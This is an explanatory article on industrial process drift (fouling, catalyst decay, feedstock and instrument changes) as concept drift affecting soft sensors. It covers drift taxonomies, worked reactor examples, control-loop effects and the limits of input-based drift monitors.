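# Industrial process drift as a case of concept drift in deployed machine learning

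## Why the models that help run a plant lose accuracy

Chemical plants, oil refineries and power stations run for years at a stretch, and their behaviour changes over that time. Deposits build up inside heat exchangers, catalysts lose activity, raw material arrives from a different supplier, and cooling water is colder in winter than in summer. Engineers call these changes process drift. Drift costs money through wasted heat or lost product. It also makes the mathematical models that help run the plant less accurate, because engineers fitted them to data from an earlier state of the equipment and their coefficients stay the same as the plant changes.

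Many of these models are soft sensors, also called inferential sensors. A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the composition of a product, from readings that are easy to take, such as temperatures, pressures and flows. According to *Data-driven Soft Sensors in the Process Industry* (Kadlec, Gabrys and Strandt, 2009), soft sensors became established over the two decades before that review. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, judge that machine learning has made more headway in soft sensing than in any other application in the process industries.

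Plants want models that estimate product quality because chemical analysis is slow. A thermometer gives a reading every few seconds, but measuring purity often requires somebody to draw a sample and send it to a laboratory. Plants typically do this once per eight-hour shift or once every 24 hours, according to Lawrence and colleagues. The laboratory result is the reference measurement (in machine learning, the label), the trusted but slow or costly value against which engineers check the model's estimate. When reference measurements are rare, a disturbance can easily push the product out of specification before anybody notices. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) gives this as the reason for wanting estimates between laboratory results.

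### A soft sensor in service

Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, describe a working example at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. A distillation column there takes in a mixture of nine light hydrocarbons. Molecules with three carbon atoms leave mostly at the top, heavier ones at the bottom, and the operators want to know how much of the main impurity remains in the bottom stream. The refinery's soft sensor computes it with one line of arithmetic:

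x = a₀ + a₁·p + a₂·T + a₃·(Q/F)

Here p and T are the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column, Q is the heat supplied there, and F is the flow of feed. Engineers fit the four constants to past laboratory results by regression, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the formula's predictions and those results.

A computer can evaluate such a formula every minute, but the data for fitting it are scarce. For more than two years of production, the refinery's archive held 32,061 sets of online readings and only 181 laboratory values. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the usual practice is to discard readings that have no matching laboratory value, which would leave fewer than 200 usable examples.

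Before a fitted formula goes into service, engineers test it on data that they kept out of the fitting. They then install it in the plant's control system and watch for a while whether its estimates follow the laboratory trend. They let a controller use the soft sensor as a measuring device only if the estimates do so, and then hand the application over to the operator in the control room. From that point, a wrong estimate has physical consequences. If the estimated impurity in the bottom stream rises above its target, the controller or the operator supplies more heat at the foot of the column to boil off the light molecules, whether or not the real impurity has risen.

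Engineers mainly maintain the model by retraining it on recent data or by applying a bias update, which Lawrence and colleagues call the more popular approach. A bias update changes only the constant a₀. If the estimate is 2.0 percent and the laboratory measures 2.4, the software raises a₀ by 0.4, or by a fraction of that if the laboratory value is itself noisy. This corrects only an offset. If the effect of temperature on composition has changed, a₂ stays wrong, and the error returns when the temperature changes.

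How often a soft sensor needs correction varies a great deal, even within one refinery. Mojto and colleagues fitted the column's formula to the first half of the record and replayed the second half, where about 28 percent of the laboratory values would have triggered a correction. On another unit, which treats heavy gas oil with hydrogen, the share was 75 percent. These figures are only a rough gauge of drift, because they depend on both how often the plant changed and how well the formula handles change.

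Nothing corrects the estimate until a new laboratory result arrives. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that sampling, analysis and retraining may take hours or days, and that biased estimates can meanwhile affect control, alarms and production scheduling.

### Fouling, catalyst decay and new feedstock

Fouling is the accumulation of deposits on a surface. It harms models most when it occurs in a heat exchanger, where a hot fluid warms a cold one through a metal wall. The heat flow is U·A·ΔT, where U is the heat transfer coefficient, A is the area of the wall and ΔT is the temperature difference across it. Deposits insulate the wall and lower U, so the same pair of temperatures corresponds to a lower heat flow than before.

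Heat exchangers in cooling-water systems can foul over a season. *Data-Driven Cooling Tower Optimization* (2024) reports that two exchangers lost 50 and 25 percent of their performance between March and September 2023. The decline clearly took months, but the percentages may be unreliable, because the paper also describes a fall from 4.5 to about 3 in the previous year as a 50 percent decrease, when it is about a third. Cleaning restores an exchanger, but it takes labour and materials, produces waste and puts the exchanger out of use for a time, so *Cleaning Schedule Optimization of Heat Exchanger Networks Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2015) treats the timing of cleaning in refineries as an optimisation problem. A model must therefore work for an exchanger that is partly fouled during most of its service and then abruptly clean.

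A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being consumed by it, but it loses activity over time. Impurities bind to its active sites (poisoning), carbon deposits (coke) cover its surface and block its pores, and heat makes its fine particles grow together, leaving less surface for the reaction. The same temperature and flow then yield less product, or a different mix of products. Catalyst decay covers a wider range of time scales than any other cause of drift. *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration* (Argyle and Bartholomew, 2015) describes decay as inevitable for all catalysts, and puts the life of a cracking catalyst, which breaks up heavy oil molecules, on the order of seconds and that of the iron catalyst in ammonia synthesis at 5 to 10 years. Decay is usually slow in a well-controlled process, but overheating a steam reformer, or feeding it too little steam, can fill the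 catalyst with carbon and shut the plant down within hours.

Some of this decay is reversible. Operators can burn off carbon with oxygen, for instance, and Bartholomew and Argyle (2015), in *Advances in Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration*, say regeneration can postpone or reverse some of the consequences. The patent text *Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods* describes the resulting plant data as following a nearly one-way trend that is slower than the production cycle and returns to a baseline after regeneration. When regeneration no longer helps, the plant has to buy a new charge of catalyst.

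Feedstock changes faster than either. Crude oils differ in density, sulphur and metals, and when a refinery switches tanks, the new crude reaches the unit within hours. At Slovnaft, for example, the hydrogen-treating unit had a soft sensor with a single input, a pressure-corrected temperature, and it had worked well for the operators. Mojto and colleagues report that new operating conditions and changes in the feedstock then made its estimates differ significantly from the laboratory results, and that the plant's management was unsure of the cause.

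A plant may not return to its earlier behaviour when the next delivery restores the old feed. Nitrogen compounds in the feed poison cracking catalysts, and Argyle and Bartholomew note that the effect generally fades within a few hours to days once the nitrogen is gone. The cobalt catalysts that turn synthesis gas into liquid fuel take weeks to months to recover from similar compounds, and sulphur stays on most metals permanently. A bad cargo can therefore alter the relation between temperature and product long after the plant has used it up, and a record of the current feed would not explain the model's error.

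### Drift of the instrument

So far the plant has changed and the instruments have measured the change correctly, but an instrument can also drift while the plant stays the same. If the thermometer at the bottom of the column gradually comes to read two degrees too high, the estimate will be off by 2·a₂.

Process drift and a faulty sensor look alike to anyone comparing estimates with laboratory results, because in both cases a gap opens and grows. The remedies differ. A faulty thermometer needs recalibration or replacement. If engineers instead retrain the soft sensor on the faulty readings, the estimates become accurate again, but only until a technician fits a new thermometer. The retrained model then errs by the same amount in the other direction. Eydam, Furtner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Differentiation between Process and Equipment Drifts in Chemical Plants* that people mistake process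 drift and equipment faults for each other, and that the two typically occur together. They separate them using additional data about the equipment, and report first results from a real plant. Laboratory results can also be unreliable. Mojto and colleagues attribute some of the corrections in their tests to large noise in the laboratory data.

### Control, and what it does to the evidence

A controller that acts on a measurement or an estimate forms a closed loop with the plant, because each action changes the plant and so affects the next reading. The simplest controllers respond in proportion to the gap between the reading and its target. A model predictive controller instead uses a model of the plant to forecast the effects of many possible sequences of moves. At each step, it picks the best sequence that stays within the plant's limits, carries out the first move, and repeats the process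 with fresh readings. A plant controlled this way may depend on two ageing models, the soft sensor that estimates the present composition and the model that forecasts the next few hours.

A closed control loop can also hide drift. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simulated heat exchanger whose controller holds the outlet temperature of the cold stream near 391 kelvin. When fouling lowers the heat transfer coefficient, U, the cold stream starts to leave cooler. The controller responds by raising the temperature of the incoming hot stream, which brings the outlet back close to its target, so anyone watching only the outlet would conclude that nothing had changed. The fouling does affect the hot inlet temperature, but only slightly. With the paper's parameters and perfect control,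 reducing U by one fifth, from 10,000 to 8,000 watts per square metre per kelvin, raises that temperature by about half a kelvin.

The paper also gives a small example of why closed-loop data can be ambiguous. Let A be the strength with which a plant responds to an input and K the strength with which the controller responds to an error. In the equations for the whole loop, A and K appear only as the product K·A. If the plant's response halves and somebody retunes the controller to react twice as strongly, the loop produces the same record as before. Engineers can recover A only if they know K. The heat exchanger is an easier case. Anantharaman and colleagues prove that U can be recovered from ordinary operating data, without deliberate test signals, if the flows and material properties are known and the controller is a simple proportional one. They tested the method only in simulation.

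The problem is worse when a soft sensor is inside the control loop, because the controller holds the estimate on target rather than the product itself. If the estimate is 0.3 percentage points too low, the controller lets the real impurity settle 0.3 points too high. The control-room screen still shows a steady line at the target, so only the reference measurement reveals the error.

### Inputs, outputs and the relation between them

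To compare all this with what machine learning calls drift, one needs a little notation. Write x for the inputs of a model and y for the quantity it estimates. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. It splits into a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs. P(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", is the distribution of the output for a given input. A soft sensor summarizes P(y|x) by returning a typical value of the composition for a given set of readings.

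In this example, which uses invented numbers, a column has one input, a bottom temperature that is either cool or warm, and one output, a product that is either within specification or off it. The engineers built their model from 100 hours of data, 20 cool and 80 warm. The product was off specification in 30 percent of the cool hours and 10 percent of the warm ones, or 6 + 8 = 14 hours in total. The table compares this period with two later periods of 100 hours each.

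| Period | Cool / warm hours | Off specification when cool / warm | Hours off specification | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When fitted | 20 / 80 | 30% / 10% | 14 | 14 |
| Colder running | 60 / 40 | 30% / 10% | 22 | 22 |
| Fouled column | 20 / 80 | 60% / 20% | 28 | 14 |

In the colder period, P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not, so the model correctly forecasts a worse product. In the fouled column, the true figure is twice the forecast, but only laboratory results would show this, because P(x) is unchanged and the thermometer readings look normal. Real soft sensors can be less accurate than this one in the colder period, because a straight line fitted over a narrow range of temperatures may be a poor guide outside it, even when the chemistry has not changed.

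Machine learning calls these cases covariate shift when only P(x) changes and concept drift when P(y|x) does, and process engineers have adopted the terms. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) classes changing raw materials, catalyst deactivation, fouling and seasonal changes as concept drift. *Review of adaptation mechanisms for data-driven soft sensors* (Kadlec, Grbić and Gabrys, 2011) uses the theory of concept drift to classify the methods that keep soft sensors up to date. Sharing a term does not show that a fouled exchanger, a spent catalyst and a new cargo of crude are the same problem that machine learning calls drift. If they are, engineers have dealt with drift for decades, using laboratory results to find out when they were wrong, and their experience may help people who keep other learned systems in service.

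## Sorting physical changes into the kinds of drift

Whether a spent catalyst counts as concept drift depends partly on the definition used. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms, because researchers were using different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They list definitions of covariate shift from seven papers. Some of these require P(y|x) to stay the same, but one requires it to change. That definition comes from a 2009 paper by Cieslak and Chawla, who is also a co-author of the 2012 paper.

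Write P_old for the distribution of the data that engineers used to fit a model, and P_new for the distribution it meets later. The two main terms then have these definitions:

- Covariate shift: P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x).
- Concept drift: P_new(y|x) ≠ P_old(y|x), whether or not P(x) changes as well.

*A survey on concept drift adaptation* (2014), by Gama and colleagues, likewise uses "concept drift" primarily for a changing relation between the inputs and the target. Other authors define the terms differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer the name "concept shift" and, for problems in which the inputs cause the output, also require that P(x) stay the same. *A Drift Handling Approach for Self-Adaptive ML Software in Scalable Industrial Processes* (2022), by Bayram, Hallin and colleagues, applies "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y), which makes covariate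 shift one kind of concept drift. *Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners* (2017), by Xu, Xu and colleagues, also starts from the joint distribution, and calls a change in P(x) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(y|x) "real drift". The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes concept shift as a change in the definitions of the labels. In a plant, that would happen if the laboratory adopted a new test for purity. Catalyst decay changes the purity the plant delivers at a given temperature, but not what "purity" means.

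Moreno-Torres and colleagues also sort problems by whether x causes y or y causes x. In credit card fraud, the customer's behaviour (x) determines whether there is fraud (y). In medical diagnosis, the disease (y) causes the symptoms (x). They define covariate shift only for problems where x causes y. The counterpart for problems where y causes x is prior probability shift, in which P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

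Some of a soft sensor's inputs are causes of the output it predicts, and others are effects. Temperature drives a chemical reaction, so it is a cause of the product's composition. At the bottom of a distillation column, temperature is largely an effect, because a liquid's composition determines its boiling point at a given pressure. The distinction matters less when the inputs determine the output exactly, because P(y|x) then stays the same even if y causes x, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out.

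### One reactor with an ageing catalyst

In this example, which again uses invented numbers, a reactor passes a raw material over a catalyst. The conversion X is the share of the raw material that reacts:

X = 1 − exp(−k·a·t)

Here k is the rate constant of the reaction, t is the time the material spends in the reactor, and a is the activity of the catalyst, which is 1 when fresh and falls as the catalyst decays. At 623 kelvin (350 °C), k·t equals 2, so a fresh catalyst converts 1 − e⁻², or 86.5 percent, of the material. The rate constant rises with temperature T in proportion to exp(−E/RT), where the activation energy E is 100 kilojoules per mole and the gas constant R is 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. The plant's soft sensor has temperature as its only input. Engineers fitted it while the catalyst was fresh, so it uses the right formula but always sets a to 1.

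Activity then falls to 0.7. If the temperature stays at 623 kelvin, true conversion falls to 1 − e⁻¹·⁴, or 75.3 percent, while the model's estimate remains 86.5 percent. The relation between temperature and conversion has changed while the inputs have stayed the same, so this is concept drift under every definition above that concerns P(y|x).

Now suppose that a controller receives frequent reference measurements and raises the temperature to keep true conversion at 86.5 percent. To bring k·a·t back to 2, the rate constant has to grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The new temperature follows from

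1/T = 1/623 − (R/E)·ln(1/0.7) = 0.0016051 − 0.0000297

which gives T = 634.7 kelvin, a rise of about 12. The product is as good as before. The model, however, still assumes a fresh catalyst, for which k·t is now 2.86, and its estimate rises to 1 − e⁻²·⁸⁶, or 94.3 percent. Both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed.

A controller can also act on the model's estimate instead of the reference measurements. At 623 kelvin the estimate is on target, so the controller doesn't change the temperature. The displayed estimate stays at 86.5 percent while true conversion is 75.3 percent.

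| History | Temperature | Activity | True conversion | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh catalyst | 623 K | 1.0 | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Decay, fixed temperature | 623 K | 0.7 | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| Decay, control on true conversion | 635 K | 0.7 | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| Decay, control on the model's estimate | 623 K | 0.7 | 75.3% | 86.5% |

Control on true conversion falls in a gap in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' scheme. They give no separate name to a simultaneous change in P(x) and P(y|x) when they list the types of shift, and they explain that the literature usually passes over it because it is rarer than the others and so hard that they "consider them impossible to solve". (Their conclusion does reserve "dataset shift" for such leftover cases, although they had earlier defined that term as any difference in the joint distribution.)

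Simultaneous changes are routine in a controlled plant because the controller changes the inputs to compensate for the decay, as it did in the fouled heat exchanger. Engineers at Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment, list a rising controller output among three signs that a heater is losing capacity. Engineers can solve the problem when they know the form of the relation. In the reactor, they can calculate a = 2/2.86 = 0.7 from a single reference measurement of 86.5 percent at 635 kelvin. The general problem is hard because P(y|x) could have changed in any way.

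Covariate shift alone can cause prediction errors if the model has the wrong form. Suppose the catalyst is still fresh and the engineers had fitted a straight line to data close to 623 kelvin, where conversion rises by 0.84 percentage points per kelvin. If the operators run the reactor 20 kelvin hotter, the line predicts an impossible conversion of 103.2 percent, while a model with the correct formula would still predict the true figure of 97.4 percent.

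### Hidden contexts, and how a measurement changes the kind of drift

Catalyst activity is a hidden context for the reactor's soft sensor because it affects conversion but is not among the sensor's inputs. Schlimmer and Granger built STAGGER (1986), and Widmer and Kubat built FLORA (1996), both early learning programs, to cope with changing concepts. Widmer and Kubat traced such changes to a context that the learner cannot observe.

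Let z be the hidden context. The relation that a model learns from x alone is an average over z:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z)·P(z|x), summed over the values of z

Even if the physics keeps P(y|x, z) constant, P(y|x) changes when some values of z become more common, as low activity does when a catalyst ages. In the table, conversion at 623 kelvin is 86.5 percent at one time and 75.3 percent at another, so no function of temperature alone can predict both values.

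If the model also takes the activity a as an input, the relation between its inputs (T, a) and conversion is X = 1 − exp(−k·a·t) in every row of the table. Only the inputs have changed, from (623, 1) to (623, 0.7) or (635, 0.7). The same reactor history is therefore concept drift for a model that has only the temperature and covariate shift for one that also has the activity. Whether a physical cause such as catalyst decay counts as concept drift or covariate shift depends on the model's inputs.

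Relabelling the problem as covariate shift does not solve it. If engineers have data only from the fresh catalyst, a was always 1, and they cannot estimate its effect by regression. Importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, weights each old case by w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x) so that the old data resemble the new inputs, but it cannot create cases at a = 0.7 when no record has that value. The engineers need either records from an earlier catalyst that aged or the formula from chemistry.

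They also need a value for the catalyst's activity, which ordinary instruments don't measure. In *Adaptive Soft Sensor Model Using Online Support Vector Regression*, Kaneko and Funatsu added time to the inputs as a substitute and kept updating the model. They report good predictions on simulated and industrial data. Time is a reasonable substitute as long as the catalyst decays steadily, but each new moment lies outside the range of times in the record, so the model always has to extrapolate. Regeneration also restores the catalyst's activity without resetting the time input. Time since the last regeneration would track the activity more closely.

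People can also assume covariate shift without checking that P(y|x) stayed the same. Bayram and colleagues worked with furnaces at Uddeholms, a Swedish steel company, that pump the air out of a vacuum chamber about once a day. Their models use the first minutes of readings from a 20-minute pumping event to forecast the lowest pressure it will reach. Collecting about 300 events takes almost a year, so the researchers wanted to use an old furnace's records for a new one, and they treated the difference between the furnaces as covariate shift. This assumes that two furnaces with the same early readings will reach the same lowest pressure, which could be false if their chambers leak differently.

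The results leave the question open. With three minutes of readings, importance weighting cut one model's average error on the new furnace from 2.8 to 1.4 percent. It cut the error on the old furnace proportionally more, from 2.5 to 0.9 percent, even though the training data came from that furnace. Unless the old furnace had changed since then, there was little shift to correct, so some of the gain must have come from something other than a difference between the furnaces.

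### Are seasons virtual drift and wear real drift?

For Xu and colleagues at General Electric, changes that come purely from the season or from operating conditions such as temperature and humidity are virtual drift, and machine degradation is real drift. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* instead classifies seasonal changes as concept drift.

The General Electric group's case study shows where their rule comes from. They modelled the power output of a gas turbine from nine signals, including ambient pressure and the temperature and humidity of the air at the compressor inlet. Compressor efficiency also affects power, but they withheld it from the model. The inputs therefore reflect a cold month but not a worn compressor. With this choice of inputs, seasonal changes are virtual drift and wear is real drift, as the rule says.

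The rule fails with other inputs. Suppose the reactor's thermometer sits at the inlet, and in winter the catalyst bed runs 5 kelvin colder than the inlet because the vessel loses more heat to the cold air. The thermometer still reads 623 kelvin and the model still estimates 86.5 percent conversion, but the bed is at 618 kelvin, where even a fresh catalyst converts only 81.9 percent. This is real drift, because the season has changed the relation between the reading and the conversion. At this one reading, the effect is the same as if the bed were warm and the catalyst had lost about 14 percent of its activity. If the engineers move the thermometer into the bed, the seasonal change becomes virtual drift again. Wear can also become virtual drift if the model's inputs include a measure of it. If the General Electric group had given their model the compressor's efficiency, the decline in efficiency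 would have been a change in the inputs.

The rule is still a reasonable guess about what plants tend to measure, because air temperature is easy to record, while activity and efficiency have to be inferred. But an engineer who relies on it without checking which inputs the model uses could mistake a seasonal error for wear, and retrain the model in January on a relation that will be wrong by June.

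### Speed of change, and contexts that return

A second set of terms describes how P(y|x) changes over time, whatever the cause. In sudden change, one relation replaces another at a single moment. In incremental change, the relation passes through intermediate states. The reactor shows this at 623 kelvin, where conversion falls from 86.5 to 83.5, 79.8 and 75.3 percent as activity falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In gradual change, in the strict sense, the old and new relations alternate, and the new one holds more and more of the time. A refinery that receives more and more cargoes from a new oilfield and runs each cargo separately would show this pattern. If it blends the cargoes in one tank, the feed passes through intermediate mixtures and the change is incremental.

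Many authors do not distinguish between these terms. Xu and colleagues, for example, call a linear decline in efficiency "gradual", though strictly it is incremental. Their "abrupt" pattern mixes declines with jumps. The efficiency drifts down from 1.0 to 0.9, jumps to 1.1 as if after maintenance, then drifts down to 0.9 and jumps to 1.1 again. Heat exchangers that are cleaned and catalysts that are regenerated follow this pattern.

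Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on how often the plant takes reference measurements. When a new crude reaches the unit over a few hours, a thermometer that reports every few seconds records the intermediate states. Daily laboratory samples show only the old relation on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, so the change is sudden for the purpose of correcting the soft sensor.

In a recurring context, the relation is P_A(y|x), then P_B(y|x), and later P_A(y|x) again. Catalyst regeneration is the clearest physical case. If it restores the activity a to 1, the model fitted to the fresh catalyst becomes correct again, and a model retrained at a = 0.7 becomes wrong. Cleaning a heat exchanger has the same effect, and switching back to a crude oil that the refinery used some months earlier may too. An engineer who has kept the old model can reuse it instead of collecting new data.

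Physical contexts often return only approximately. If a regeneration restores the activity to 0.95, the conversion is 85.0 percent, while the old model predicts 86.5 percent, which may be close enough. Maintenance can also leave equipment better than before. In the General Electric simulation, the first repair raises the turbine's efficiency to 1.1, above anything in its earlier record, and only the second repair returns the turbine to an earlier state.

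One context can also recur after another has changed. If a crude comes back after ageing has reduced the catalyst's activity from 1 to 0.8, the earlier combination of feed and catalyst has not recurred. Operators choosing from a library of old models indexed by crude would then get a model that matches the oil but not the catalyst's current condition. The problem gets worse when the feed itself changes the catalyst, as a cargo high in sulphur can. A refinery can avoid some of the problem by making the name of the crude a model input, which leaves only the catalyst as a hidden context.

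### The process engineers' own scheme

Some engineers, such as Kadlec in *On robust and adaptive soft sensors* (2009), adopted the vocabulary of machine learning. Kaneko and Funatsu instead published a scheme in 2013 that sorts soft sensor failures by the shape of the change in a plot of y against x. Funatsu's lecture slides, *Soft Sensor* (2016), show three shapes (a shift of the y-values, a shift of the x-values and a change of slope) and combine each with three speeds (gradual, rapid and abrupt).

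For a straight-line relation, one formula covers all three shapes:

y = b·(x − c) + d

A shift of the y-values changes d, a shift of the x-values changes c, and a change of slope changes b. The scheme is meant for choosing a remedy, and Funatsu's slides rate three families of adaptive model against each combination. A time-difference model predicts the change in y from the change in x since an earlier measurement. Moving-window modelling refits the model to the most recent data, and just-in-time modelling builds a new model for each prediction from the most similar stored cases. The table translates the slides' circles, triangles and crosses into good, fair and poor, and lists the ratings in the order gradual, rapid, abrupt.

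| Shape of the change | Time-difference model | Moving-window model | Just-in-time model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of y-values | good, good, good | good, fair, poor | poor, poor, poor |
| Shift of x-values | good, good, good | good, fair, poor | good, good, good |
| Change of slope | poor, poor, poor | good, fair, poor | fair, fair, fair |

The formula explains most of these ratings. Subtracting the values at two times gives Δy = b·Δx, which no longer contains c or d. A time-difference model is therefore unaffected by either shift, except when the shift falls between the two times, but it fails when b changes. A moving-window model learns any new relation once enough recent data have come in, so its performance depends on how fast the relation changes. For a rapid change of slope, the slides raise its rating from fair to good because of a later method from Funatsu's own group. A just-in-time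 model fails after a shift of the y-values because the stored cases with the most similar inputs have the old outputs. It is rated good for a shift of the x-values, presumably on the assumption that the shifted inputs lie away from the old ones, so that the most similar cases are recent.

*Ensemble Locally-Weighted Partial Least Squares Model and Its Application to Industrial Plants* (Kaneko and Funatsu, 2015) attributes growing error to the familiar physical causes, but Funatsu's slides do not match each cause to a shape of drift. The reactor suggests why that would be difficult. Near 623 kelvin, conversion rises by 0.84 points per kelvin with the fresh catalyst and by 1.07 with the aged one. The model's error is 11.1 points at 623 kelvin and 7.8 at 635. Decay has therefore both shifted the y-values and changed the slope. A time-difference model would remove most of the error at a constant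 temperature, but some would return whenever the temperature changed.

Shifts of x and y can also be impossible to tell apart. The formula above is the same as y = b·x + (d − b·c), so with a single input, the data determine only the combined constant d − b·c, not c and d separately. With the fresh catalyst, a thermometer that reads 2 kelvin too high causes the same error as a real drop of 1.7 points in conversion.

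The engineers' scheme and the probabilistic one overlap less than their wording suggests. A shift of the x-values is concept drift if the thermometer reads high, even though it sounds like covariate shift, because the relation between the reading and the conversion has changed. If the reactor merely runs hotter, a correct model remains correct and there is no failure to classify. As kinds of failure, all three shapes are therefore mainly subdivisions of concept drift. They are more useful than the probabilistic terms for repairing a soft sensor, because an engineer who knows only that P(y|x) has changed cannot tell whether correcting a constant will be enough.

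### Time lags and the controller's effect on the data

Both schemes compare a value of x with a value of y as if the plant responded at once. Real equipment responds with a delay, and the delay can drift too. Suppose operators raise the temperature of the reactor with its fresh catalyst from 623 to 635 kelvin, and conversion takes one hour to cover 63 percent of the distance to its new value of 94.3 percent. The model's estimate jumps to 94.3 percent at once, but actual conversion is 91.4 percent after an hour. If the response slows so that the same progress takes two hours, the model's estimate is unchanged, but conversion is only 89.5 percent after one hour, although it still ends at 94.3 percent.

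The slowdown alters P(y|x) only while the temperature is changing, so the amount of apparent concept drift depends on how often operators change the temperature. A plant that holds it steady for months would show none. Engineers could restore a fixed relation by adding past temperatures to the inputs, but the slower response would then count as concept drift in the larger model.

Control engineers use the term "plant-model mismatch", which covers such changes. Zhai and Shardt, in *Performance-Based Plant-Model-Mismatch Detection in Soft-Sensor Control Loops*, define it as a difference between the dynamics of the original model and the actual behaviour of the process. They measure mismatch by its effect on the whole control loop, using an index that is 0 when model and plant agree and approaches 1 as the loop nears the limit of guaranteed stability. By this measure, how serious a mismatch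 is depends partly on the controller, which definitions of drift in terms of P(x) and P(y|x) do not take into account.

Controllers also undermine the division between problems where x causes y and those where y causes x. When a controller holds the reactor's true conversion on target, temperature affects conversion through the chemistry and conversion affects temperature through the controller, so the data reflect both effects. If the controller works perfectly, the record shows temperature rising by 12 kelvin while conversion stays constant, and a regression on that record would estimate that temperature has no effect on conversion.

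When the controller acts on the estimate instead, routine corrections can make one change look like several. Suppose the reactor is at a = 0.7 and the display shows 86.5 percent when a laboratory result of 75.3 arrives. A full bias update lowers the estimate by 11.1 points. The controller responds by raising the temperature by about 21 kelvin, until the corrected estimate is back at 86.5. True conversion is then 92.6 percent, because the correction was right at 623 kelvin but is too large at 644. The next laboratory result reduces the correction to 5.0 points, the controller cools the reactor, and true conversion drops to 82.1. After the following result, it rises to 89.1. The swings shrink until conversion settles at 86.5, provided that the catalyst stays the same. Anyone who classified drift from the bias corrections would count a series of shifts in the y-values, some down and some up,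 although the catalyst changed only once, before the first correction.

A controller also limits which data exist. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss a similar case in credit scoring, where a lender learns whether people repay only if it approved their loans. If the lender follows a fixed rule, some kinds of applicant never appear in the data, and importance weighting may fail. Likewise, a controller that keeps a reactor between 620 and 640 kelvin leaves no record of what happens at 650. When the catalyst has aged enough that the plant needs 650, the engineers have neither old nor new data for that temperature.

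Because the controller is part of the problem, engineers can sometimes repair the loop without changing the model. Zhai and Shardt, in *Performance Change Recovery in Soft-Sensor Control Loops*, give two reasons to do this. Bad data may get into a model update, and updates usually draw on a narrower range of conditions than the original fit. In their simulation of three connected water tanks, they let a mismatch of about 25 percent build up until performance became unacceptable at around 7,000 seconds. Their method then recalculated the controller to cancel the effect of the mismatch, and performance was back to normal by about 7,800 seconds, although the soft sensor was still out of date.

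## What theory says about detecting and following drift

Laboratory results are scarce, but the instruments alone cannot reveal drift when P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same, as in the earlier example of the fouled column. Any monitor of the inputs computes its result from the input readings, so if their distribution hasn't changed, an alarm is exactly as likely after the change as before it. More data or a better formula makes no difference. The soft sensor's own estimates don't help either, because a fixed formula calculates them from the same readings.

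*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument, and in its tests a pure change in P(y|x) moved none of the monitored quantities. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves the same limit for monitors that pool forecasts of a model's errors, and illustrates it with sets of 10,000 images. When the images were corrupted, which changes P(x), the monitor ranked a bad set above a good one 95.5 percent of the time. Relabelling the images, which changes only P(y|x), reduced that figure to 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

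Importance weighting also fails when P(x) has not changed, because the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x) is then 1 for every old case. *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out that the weights therefore contain no corrective signal.

### What monitors of the inputs can catch

Because controllers compensate for drift, P(x) rarely stays perfectly still in a plant, and a monitor of the inputs often has something to detect. Two common ones are Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error (SPE). Both start from a principal-component model, which describes many correlated readings by a few weighted sums of them:

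T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ

SPE = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here tᵢ is the i-th weighted sum, λᵢ is its usual variance, and x̂ⱼ is the value of reading xⱼ reconstructed from the sums alone. T² is large when the plant is far from its usual state along a direction in which it normally varies, while SPE is large when the usual relationships between the readings no longer hold.

Suppose two neighbouring thermometers in a column have a correlation of 0.9, and each reading is expressed in standard deviations from its mean. The weighted sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2 then has a variance of 1.9, and the remaining direction has a variance of 0.1. If the readings are normally distributed, T² exceeds a limit of 6.63 one percent of the time, and SPE exceeds a limit of 0.66 equally often.

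| Readings | T² | SPE | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4.2 | 0 | none |
| 3 and 3 | 9.5 | 0 | T² |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 2.0 | SPE |

In the last row, each thermometer is within one standard deviation of its mean, so checking either one alone would find nothing. But neighbouring thermometers should not disagree like this, and SPE detects the disagreement, which makes it good at catching a drifting instrument.

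Neither T² nor SPE includes the product's composition. If a catalyst loses activity at a fixed temperature, both stay within their limits. If a controller raises the temperature to compensate, T² may rise, but it would rise just as much if operators raised the temperature on purpose. T² and SPE also compress all the readings into two numbers, so some changes in the inputs leave both unchanged. In the example, readings of 2 and 2 give the same values as readings of −2 and −2.

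*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Szabadváry, 2026) gives a general form of this weakness for a family of monitors that score each case by how typical it is. These monitors cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. In one demonstration, images of handwritten letters replaced images of digits, and the monitor did not respond because the letters had been chosen to have matching scores.

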